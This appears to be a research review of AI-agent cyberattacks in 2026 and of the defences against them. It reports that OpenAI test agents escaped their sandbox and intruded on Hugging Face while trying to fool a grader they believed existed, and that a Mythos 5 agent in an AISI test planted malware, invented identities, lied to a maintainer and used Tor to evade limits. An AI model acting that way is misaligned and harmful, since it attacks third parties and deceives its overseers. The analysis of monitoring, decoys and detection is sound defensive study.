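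Models can write working exploits for newly disclosed flaws. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in print-management servers made by PaperCut. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Three days later, a campaign that probably also relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organizations. In one of them, the attackers went from a first foothold to control of the domain within minutes. AI's reported role in that campaign was to build the exploits, so the campaign isn't evidence that an attack ran without an operator.

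### An agent designed for 100,000 actions

In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the full instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The agent searches the internet for unprotected AI services so that it can run on somebody else's model at the owner's expense. Symantec captured the instructions through a honeypot, a decoy it had set up to imitate such a service.

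They covered about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, attacking common web software, stealing databases and passwords, and managing infected machines. The agent was also meant to install cryptocurrency-mining software and reinfect compromised systems. None of the techniques was new.

The honeypot recorded the instructions but didn't run the attacker's tools, so Symantec's capture shows that somebody built the agent and that its search for free models was under way, but not that it ever broke into anything. The 100,000 actions are an upper limit, and an agent can easily use up thousands of them on repeated mistakes.

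The agent's competence would also depend on which model it hijacked. A stolen key to a commercial service might give it one of the best models available, but a model on an exposed hobby server might be too weak to follow a plan. A weak model may be enough to mine cryptocurrency on badly protected machines.

Even less is known about an attack in Spain. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, reported on 17 September that an autonomous agent had scanned a Spanish company for flaws and then accessed files and data. Investigators were still working on the case, so the description of the attacker as autonomous was provisional. The two reported stages are also little evidence of competence, because getting from a scan to a file can take dozens of steps, or just one if a folder has been left open.

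### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Their actual task came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

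*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

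The attack on Hugging Face started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Many agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat. On 8 July, one of them posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had exchanged more than a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

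Here are the main steps of the attack, with times in UTC:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent found two working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet |
| Rest of 10 July | Agents tried to create accounts, apparently without success, and asked for access to private datasets, which they got in a few cases |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The agent that had found the credentials uploaded a malicious dataset that made a server reveal its files |
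| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent got its own code running on a Hugging Face server, and agents began moving to other machines |
| Early 12 July | Agents reached private database records and private code |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stopped running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the rest |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruders collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. They got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials that the company's services used. The company found no sign that they had tampered with public models, public datasets or the software it distributes. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July, peaking on the third day. This fits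 the timeline from Wijk and colleagues, who found that agents joined in large numbers on 11 July.

The steps required very different levels of skill. Using a login that somebody has left on the internet is among the most basic hacking techniques. OpenAI found that the agents had also used exposed credentials belonging to other organizations. But they needed more than exposed logins to run code on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's first statement, which Moyo (2026) quotes at length in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws. They then moved from machine to machine, which the agents in the Singapore exercise had never managed. This was also a real company's network with a working detection system, not a cyber range.

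### How the agents coordinated

The agents divided up the work without a human. The agent that had started the message board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work traceable to the newcomer. Other agents took over coordinating the Hugging Face attack and gave participants separate lines of work. The agents developed signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, though they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

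Some experiments on the board would probably ruin the task of any agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent working alone has no reason to run such an experiment, and couldn't use the result if it did.

The main advantage for an attack was that when one agent out of hundreds found a way past an obstacle, it posted the method and the others continued from there. In the earlier calculations, one agent had to get through every step itself. Sharing methods makes a long chain of steps much easier to complete, even for agents that individually fail most of the time.

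Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, and found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They worry that it made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

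### A mistaken belief that hundreds of agents shared

The agents did not need the attack to pass their tasks. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. They did not submit the flags because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, but OpenAI ran no such check.

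Much of the agents' later work, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how this grader worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's first statement, which gave only preliminary findings, said the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were more interested in the scoring than in stealing answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution.

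The mistaken belief spread the way false entries can spread through a scaffold's memory. The first agent's handover notes described the grader as strict, and the new agent based a programme of work for hundreds of agents on that description. The description was still wrong after the later successes.

Yet the same agents checked technical claims quite well. Before hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, a second agent had reproduced the method for reading its files, and another had compared a calculated flag with a real one. The newcomer that organized much of the work asked others to look for evidence that Hugging Face's systems also ran the ExploitGym targets, and to report negative results too. They found none, and the newcomer seems to have stopped pursuing the attack. Lohrasbi and colleagues rarely saw this kind of adaptation in their agents.

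The difference is probably how quickly an agent could find out it was wrong. An agent trying a method on a server can see at once whether it works. The grader, if it existed, would return a result only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Agents set up ways to send back information after submission, but apparently never found out that the check did not exist.

### What stopped the attack

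Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort through security data, and several signals together revealed the compromise. It first tried to analyse the attacker's logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

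Most of the attack was over by the time the agents were locked out. The eleven agents that the investigators identified as its main coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped together, but suspect that some outside process ended their runs. The attack had also produced nothing useful about scoring, which they say contributed to the decline in activity.

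Some of the remaining agents understood what had happened when their access failed. One told the others that its Hugging Face credential was now definitely invalid. Another mistook an error message for a sign of an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. A human intruder would have been more likely to suspect that somebody had noticed the break-in. The incident can't show how well the agents would have coped with a determined effort to remove them, because the most important ones were no longer running.

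OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face, the victim, to understand what OpenAI's agents had done. After Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected it. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Meanwhile, agents had compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

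Hugging Face could not tell from its logs which model was behind the attack, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and an unrestricted open model. Criminals had access to neither the main model behind the attack nor the unrestricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues think the normal safeguards on the public version would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The intrusion is therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of what attackers could do in July. Reproducing it would also take a lot of compute, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

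### Invented identities in AISI's test

AISI's incident began on 25 July. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Agents using Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of 43 runs, and an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of 35 runs. The runs were not independent, which makes the two models' rates harder to compare. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

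In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing the code, and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old GitHub user, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media. The agent denied wrongdoing. It then replaced the malicious code with a new version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent also used a second account to try to discredit Demir. The maintainer refused the change.

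Part of the agent's activity did briefly work. A GitHub user who was suspicious of some of its code ran that code in a container, an isolated software environment, prepared for the purpose. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the agent gained full control of the container, tried to keep its access and looked for GitHub credentials, but recovered nothing.

The agent carried out much of the preparation competently, including the research, the code and the false accounts. Most cyber ranges can't test this kind of attack because they have no people to deceive. The agent's cover story failed because the people it had to persuade could read the code themselves, and each new lie gave them more to be suspicious of. A less careful maintainer who had received no warning might have accepted the change, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented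 a worse outcome.

The agent also misjudged its situation, though it is unclear how badly. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. AISI calls the evidence on this point mixed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, much as the impossible ExploitGym tasks had. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

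AISI noticed the agent's activity because the agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to bypass some of GitHub's limits. Tor may have hidden the agent from GitHub, but the traffic stood out on AISI's own network and set off an alert on 28 July. AISI's staff found the malicious code change, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for about three days, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

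## Performance against monitored and defended networks

The agents in AISI's test were active for about three days before anybody stopped them. A company with a good security team would try to react much sooner, so an attacking agent would need different skills. A failed attempt can reveal the agent, and once the defenders respond, what it learned an hour ago may no longer be true.

Retries become much less valuable under these conditions. In an earlier calculation, an agent had an 80% chance of success on each try and up to three tries at each of 32 steps. If it noticed every failure, it completed the attack 77% of the time. Suppose that each failed try now also carries a risk that the defenders notice the agent and remove it for good:

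| Risk per failed try | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. A successful attack involves about seven failed tries, and on a defended network any of them could end the attack. Getting a step right the first time therefore matters more there than on an undefended network, where an agent can recover from errors once it notices them.

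Most tests carry no risk of detection. In April 2026 AISI planned to add ranges with endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity) and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy included only part of what AISI had planned, because it had automated protection on its computers but nobody to respond to alerts.

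### AI defenders on simple networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment in which defenders responded to the attacker. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of about half the steps on The Last Ones when it had a large token budget. In this experiment, it received an entry point and a goal, but no network map or passwords. A human started each run with one message and typed "continue" if the agent paused, but gave no advice.

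On undefended networks, the agent captured 14 of 27 flags in a commercial practice lab with 15 machines, and 67 of 164 across eight simulated networks on a platform called MHBench. The researchers then added defending agents to two of the MHBench networks. These agents read system logs and network traffic, and could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords or isolate machines. They ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. Each run lasted an hour.

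| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

On the larger network, protecting a single machine achieved almost nothing, because the attacker could use nine other web servers with the same flaw. Protecting every machine stopped the attack completely, and a single agent controlling all 30 machines did this for $1 to $2 in model costs.

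But these perfect scores are partly due to how the experiment was scored. The defenders set the firewalls on all 30 machines to reject incoming connections, which made every server unreachable. If Marlow Freight did that, no customer could book a lorry. The experiment counted only the flags that the attacker captured, so defenders lost no points for cutting off legitimate users.

### AI defenders on more complex networks

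The researchers also used two networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. These had fewer machines than the larger MHBench network but were more complex. One imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender knew the whole network, had administrator passwords for it and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

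| Network | Defender | Machines taken | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare and government | None | All 15, plus one outside the original plan | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Healthcare and government | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
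| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

At the technology company, the Opus defender changed every domain password and blocked the attacker's address after 6,192 attempts to guess a login, but it left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found a record of the password changes in the logs, and used one of the new passwords to take over the domain. Lohrasbi and colleagues would have counted this as real adaptation, because the attacker lost its access and regained it another way.

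Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that this defender tripled the time to compromise and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. Both figures seem too favourable. The run lasted 12 hours, but the attacker took the decisive step, copying the domain's password data, after about four and a half. An earlier undefended run had also ended with only six machines compromised, because the workstations crashed. Each defender was run only once on each network, so the drop from 11 compromised machines to 6 may not be due to the defender.

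On the healthcare and government network, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and failed. It is unclear whether active defence made the difference, because the alias2-mini defender achieved the same result while doing little that was useful. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and watched the internal network while the attacker was targeting the outward-facing mail servers. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out in that run. Even without a defender, the attacker had needed far longer than seven hours to take the whole network.

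Defending agents evidently need operational competence too. At the technology company, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini did not save any machines. After detecting the attacker, it changed no domain passwords, left the monitoring system open and, in the fourth hour, locked itself out of its own computer.

According to the paper's abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the technology company, where the attacker took six machines, compared with 11 without a defender. The range excludes the runs in which an agent protected only one machine, and the run in which alias2-mini made no difference. It would be fairer to say that a competent, well-placed defender can stop an early-2026 agent, but an incompetent or badly placed one may have no effect.

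*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares different defenders but does not vary the quality of the evidence they see. *ZERO-APT* (2026) is designed to vary that quality across three levels. Its defender is a language model that reads system logs and never sees the attacker's plans. At the weakest level, the logs include the noise of normal activity, and the defender has no ready-made detection rules. The middle level, meant to represent an ordinary corporate security team, adds four rules and removes the noise. The strongest adds information about the attacker's methods. The middle level is rather generous to the defender, since real security teams' logs always include ordinary activity.

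### What monitoring caught in AISI's own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that tested agents on a copy of the institute's live research platform, with the same detection systems as the original but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see. One model found a way to reach other users' data by chaining five independent steps, for less than £150 in tokens.

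In the exercise AISI reports, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to assume other credentials. AISI does not report whether those alerts came early enough for a person to stop the agent.

### The traces that agents leave

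Investigators of real attacks also describe agents as noisy. Otto reports Google's view that automated attack tools such as exploit_agent trade stealth for speed and leave obvious forensic traces even when they succeed.

Unit 42 describes two kinds of traces in its ransomware case and its advice to defenders. Some are files, such as the structured text notes that agents used to pass information to each other and the cache folders that Python programs leave behind. Others are patterns of behaviour, such as bursts of requests, several logins in parallel, and server replies that switch rapidly between refusal and acceptance as the agent works through a list. A company's AI models may also receive requests from an account that has never used them.

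The behavioural traces are probably more durable than the notes and folders, which depend on the scaffold and may look different in its next version. Any agent that tests many logins quickly will produce many refusals. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attack on the healthcare and government network set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, or more than two per second. At the technology company, the agent attempted 6,192 logins. Marlow would take about three weeks to collect that many failed logins if each of its 300 employees mistyped a password once a day.

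But noise helps defenders only if somebody reacts in time. The ransomware attacker left some of these traces and still finished in under ten hours. The only control that Unit 42 credits with blocking a step was branch protection, which works without anyone noticing the attack. Hugging Face's intruders were also active for days before the company locked them out.

### Whether agents will stay noisy

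The same experiment provides the best evidence that noise is a weakness of the agents. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed their attacker to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it scanned ports and guessed passwords so heavily that the defender easily noticed it. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made their defenders look better than they would against a quieter attacker. The attacker lost its access when it was detected, so its noise can't have been a sensible choice. OpenHands' eight repeated break-ins in the Singapore exercise also fit this explanation, although nobody was monitoring that network.

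Criminals, however, often have little reason to be quiet. The FortiGate attacker moved on whenever a target proved difficult, and being detected at one company would not have mattered much. A ransomware attacker only has to stay hidden until the data is encrypted, and then announces the break-in. Test agents had even less reason to be quiet on AISI's older ranges, which imposed no penalty for setting off an alarm. Their noise there is poor evidence that they couldn't have been quieter.

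A spy who wants to read a company's mail for a year needs stealth. The espionage operation GTG-1002 still ran at several requests per second. But Anthropic measured that rate on its own systems, across roughly 30 targets, so the rate does not measure how conspicuous the agents were to any one victim.

The noise probably comes partly from mistakes and partly from haste. Noise from mistakes should decrease as models improve, because an agent that understands a network needs fewer failed attempts to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, which would also have given a security team less time to notice it. Noise from haste will last as long as attackers value speed over secrecy. Nobody appears to have published a test of how quiet the Astra models can be against a security team that responds to them, so the Opus 4.6 results are a weak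 basis for assuming that agents will remain easy to detect.

Even the faster Astra model needed a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy, about 19 times as long as the Opus defender took to detect and shut out its attacker on the healthcare and government network. But that defender had every advantage, and a real team might take days.

### Decoys and planted information

Defenders can also exploit an agent's readiness to believe that it has succeeded. A decoy credential is a login that opens nothing of value and that no employee has any reason to use, so anyone who tries it is probably an intruder. Suppose a defender places two decoys next to the one login that an intruder needs, and an agent tries the three in random order. The agent has a two-in-three chance of setting off an alarm before it gets in. Testing every login is sensible on an undefended network, but it can expose the agent on a network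 with decoys.

Defenders can also mislead the operator by planting information that leads the agent to report a false success. If the agent steals a fake customer contract and reports it as genuine, the operator may stop searching or try to sell something worthless.

The basic methods are much older than AI agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu et al., 2026) recounts that researchers proposed in 2005 to divert suspicious visitors to a copy of a service, and in 2013 to store decoy passwords among real ones. In late 2024 two teams built honeypots containing hidden instructions that made attacking agents reveal themselves or sabotage their own work. Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, so most newer designs control what the agent finds as it pursues its own goal.

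Roh and colleagues tested one of these designs. Before an attack, a language model reads a website's source code and plans fake pages, fake credentials and hints that lead to them. A conventional program then watches each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake credential, opens a decoy page or attacks a part of the site that the model flagged as vulnerable, the program silently diverts all their later requests to an isolated copy of the site. The copy has the same flaws but contains only a fake secret. Planning cost about $2 per website.

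| Attacker | Tasks | Real site compromised, no defence | Real site compromised, with decoys and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's defended runs on the 40 older tasks were missing or invalid, so the zero result on those tasks is based on 31 runs. The agents did not become worse at hacking. ARTEX's exploit worked in 26 of its 60 defended tasks, but only on the copy. The program typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests.

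Only some of this success depended on fooling the agent. In 28 of the 51 valid runs with ARTEX, the program identified the agent when it attacked a part of the site that the planning model had predicted it would attack. Decoys and fake pages gave it away in the other 23. A conventional filter might therefore have caught many of the same attacks, and Roh and colleagues did not compare their design with one that blocks the visitor. They also made identification easy by giving each attacker its own connection. An attacker on the internet can return looking like a new visitor, and the program would have to identify it again.

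The planted secrets test more directly how easily ARTEX is deceived. Across these experiments and a second version of the defence, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In 20 of those 30, it had no working exploit, so its only apparent success was the planted secret. In five runs, it correctly identified one item as a decoy but then reported another fake as genuine. In one of these five, it found that a password from a file did not work but still treated a secret key from the same file as genuine.

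Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs. This may be because stronger models are harder to fool, but the two attackers also used different scaffolds, and the researchers had asked Opus 4.8 to note any decoys it saw. The defence still cut its successes from 26 to 5. Diverting an attacker to a copy works even if the agent doubts what it finds there, as long as the defender has identified the attacker in time.

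Roh and colleagues cite two other designs, with different results. *AgentSnare* lures agents to a simulated machine and allowed no real compromise on 15 tasks. *AgentTrap* places fake pages beside the vulnerable one and only lowered the success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. Both leave the real flaw within reach, so they depend on the agent choosing the decoy.

### Where a decoy has to be

An agent may ignore decoys if it already has a way in. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a small model attacking a test service that accidentally revealed a real key. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and copied the protected records in six requests.

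Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model to separate the effect of decoys from that of ordinary repairs. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none with it closed. Replacing the leak with a decoy key could not reduce theft further, but it identified the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 sessions. In a separate check, the attacker's next request was refused within about a third of a second after an alert from a decoy login, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests.

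In another session, a legitimate AI agent had a valid key in its instructions but used the decoy key it found, and the system cut off its access. Decoys have traditionally produced few false alarms because employees don't try logins they happen to find, but companies that give routine work to AI agents can no longer fully rely on this. Ghifiardi recommends limited, easily reversed responses, such as the 15-minute block used in the experiment. The models had only 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the fact that they fell for decoys is weak evidence that a strong attacker would.

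Stronger agents may recognize a trap. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attacking agent that identified widely available honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% when they did not. Standard decoys that anyone can download and study are therefore a poor choice against a prepared attacker. But recognizing a trap doesn't always change an agent's behaviour. ARTEX, for example, reported a secret from a file it had reason to distrust.

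### Identifying the attacking model

A trap can also reveal which AI is behind an attack, something Hugging Face could not work out from its logs. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that require an intruder to supply information before receiving what looks like a valuable credential. For example, the agent may have to name its model or write a short explanation of a change it wants to make. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, so the text helps identify the model even if the agent gives a false name.

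The method picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. It also identified which of four scaffolds the agent was using in 92% of runs, based on signs such as how long the agent waited for a slow reply. These rates apply only to models and scaffolds the researchers had already studied. An attacker using a newly released or heavily altered model would be harder to identify, and an agent that never enters the trap provides no text to compare.

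## What defenders should expect and prepare for

Decoys work because agents make mistakes, but an operator can correct many of those mistakes. The evidence from 2026 supports planning for a person who directs agents and steps in when they go wrong. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes intrusions that agents carried out with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) counts more than ten of these campaigns between July and September. In each one, the attackers planted a webshell through a vulnerable web application, then handed the attack to an agent. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes a ransomware attack in which some parts showed a person at the keyboard and others showed an agent working in a loop.

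Relying on an agent to fail is a weak defence when a human operator can help it. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its attacks alone, and its operator can rescue half of the attacks in which it gets stuck. Together they complete 65%. The agent's own failure rate can also drop suddenly, as it did on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much those models would help a human attacker.

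Some failed attacks also do as much damage as successful ones. JadePuffer's attackers could not collect a ransom, but the victim still lost its data.

### Skilled operators, unskilled operators and unattended systems

A skilled operator will probably leave the routine work to agents and take over at the difficult points. Companies with something worth stealing should assume that operator will get past the first obstacle and try other routes after a refusal. They should also expect successful methods to spread quickly. The criminal behind GTG-50020 reused one route against about thirty companies in four days, so a company that hears of a break-in at a competitor may have only days to close the same gap.

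Defenders are likely to face far more unskilled attackers. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that ready-made frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs, because they can chain reconnaissance, vulnerability testing and the steps that follow. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports that attackers using ARTEX have obtained high privileges in under three hours, and that some campaigns cost as much as $1,500 in AI fees. According to an FBI alert quoted in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), most of these attackers use Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are capable and cheap, and they comply without visible resistance when the attacker presents the work as penetration testing. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub soon after the abuse began, but attackers already had copies.

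These operators mostly look for known weaknesses, and many will give up on a company that has none. Ordinary maintenance therefore protects a firm like Marlow Freight better against them than against a spy who wants one customer's contracts.

An unattended system may attack at any hour, and it doesn't choose victims for who they are. A system like exploit_agent can attack any site running software that a vendor has just patched. Not all such systems belong to criminals. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

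An unsupervised agent may also break things for no gain. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some recent attacks in Britain caused downtime, while others left a foothold for agents or people to use later. A company that finds an abandoned foothold should therefore treat it as the start of an attack, even if the agent that made it got no further. Backups also matter more against unsupervised agents, because there may be nobody to negotiate with and no decryption key to buy.

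### What the NCSC expects

The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a separate NCSC assessment, draws on classified intelligence and open sources and projects the threat to 2028.

The agency has published several forecasts for that year. It thinks it "highly likely" that somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China and Russia will routinely use AI in their cyber operations (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). It also thinks attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, as its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech covered in RUSI's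 *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. British government analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80 to 90% and "likely" to mean roughly 55 to 75%.

These forecasts already look cautious. By November 2026, the American agency CISA had responded to numerous intrusions that used ARTEX or similar frameworks, some of them at critical infrastructure organizations (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). The NCSC may mean something narrower by AI-powered malware, such as a malicious program that consults a model while it runs, but attackers are already exploiting known flaws in bulk.

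The NCSC's November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, responded to the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reports that the NCSC found attackers exploiting no new weaknesses and wrote that established good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The agency also found the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be quieter.

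After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC called on organizations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security scheme, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, and that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

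Good practice is strong protection against the attacks of late 2026, but its value against the strongest models is uncertain. The November post's claim that good practice prevents nearly everything is about real attackers, who mostly use cheap open-weight models against neglected systems. The December post is about the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, attacking a network where nobody responded to alerts. That network, Zero Energy, followed many good practices but still fell in every completed run with an Astra model.

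The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. A company that starts replacing its old servers now might finish before then, but probably won't if it waits for the first such attack.

### An attack that starts at ten in the evening

Suppose an attack on Marlow Freight begins at 10 p.m. and sets off its first alert at 10:30. Software could cut off the affected machines automatically at 10:35, a technician on call could do it at 11, or the security team could read the alert at 9 the next morning and take an hour to decide what to do.

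An alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour, according to Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, quoted in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026).

The table shows what share of its working time each of three attacks would have used before the response. The durations come from AISI's test and Unit 42's ransomware case.

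| Attack | Duration | Software, 10:35 p.m. | Technician, 11 p.m. | Team, 10 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest Zero Energy run | 5 h 18 min | 11% | 19% | Finished |
| Ransomware attack | Just under 10 h | 6% | 10% | Finished |
| Median run by GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 h | 4% | 6% | 78% |

The first attack ends at 3:18 a.m. and the second before 8 a.m., both before anybody at Marlow has read the alert. The third is still running when the team responds at 10 a.m. If it had started on a Friday, the team would have taken 60 hours to respond, and even GPT-6 Astra, with its median of 42.6 hours, would have finished on Sunday afternoon.

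Against attacks of this length, a technician who can be reached by phone is nearly as good as automatic containment. Marlow can get most of the benefit of automatic containment without buying new software by deciding in advance who may disconnect which systems. CISA similarly recommends that organizations name people who can carry out containment steps that management has approved and staff have tested.

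Some attacks move much too fast for defenders to respond by phone. Decipher summarizes Microsoft's analysis of an intrusion at an internet provider by an attacker using a framework called CyberStrikeAI. The attacker was querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft could recover, and had planted webshells on three more servers by 13 minutes. Defenders contained the attack within a few hours, which is fast by most standards, but even a reaction after 35 minutes, like that of Marlow's software, would have been too late to protect the records. Only limiting what the first server could reach would have kept them safe.

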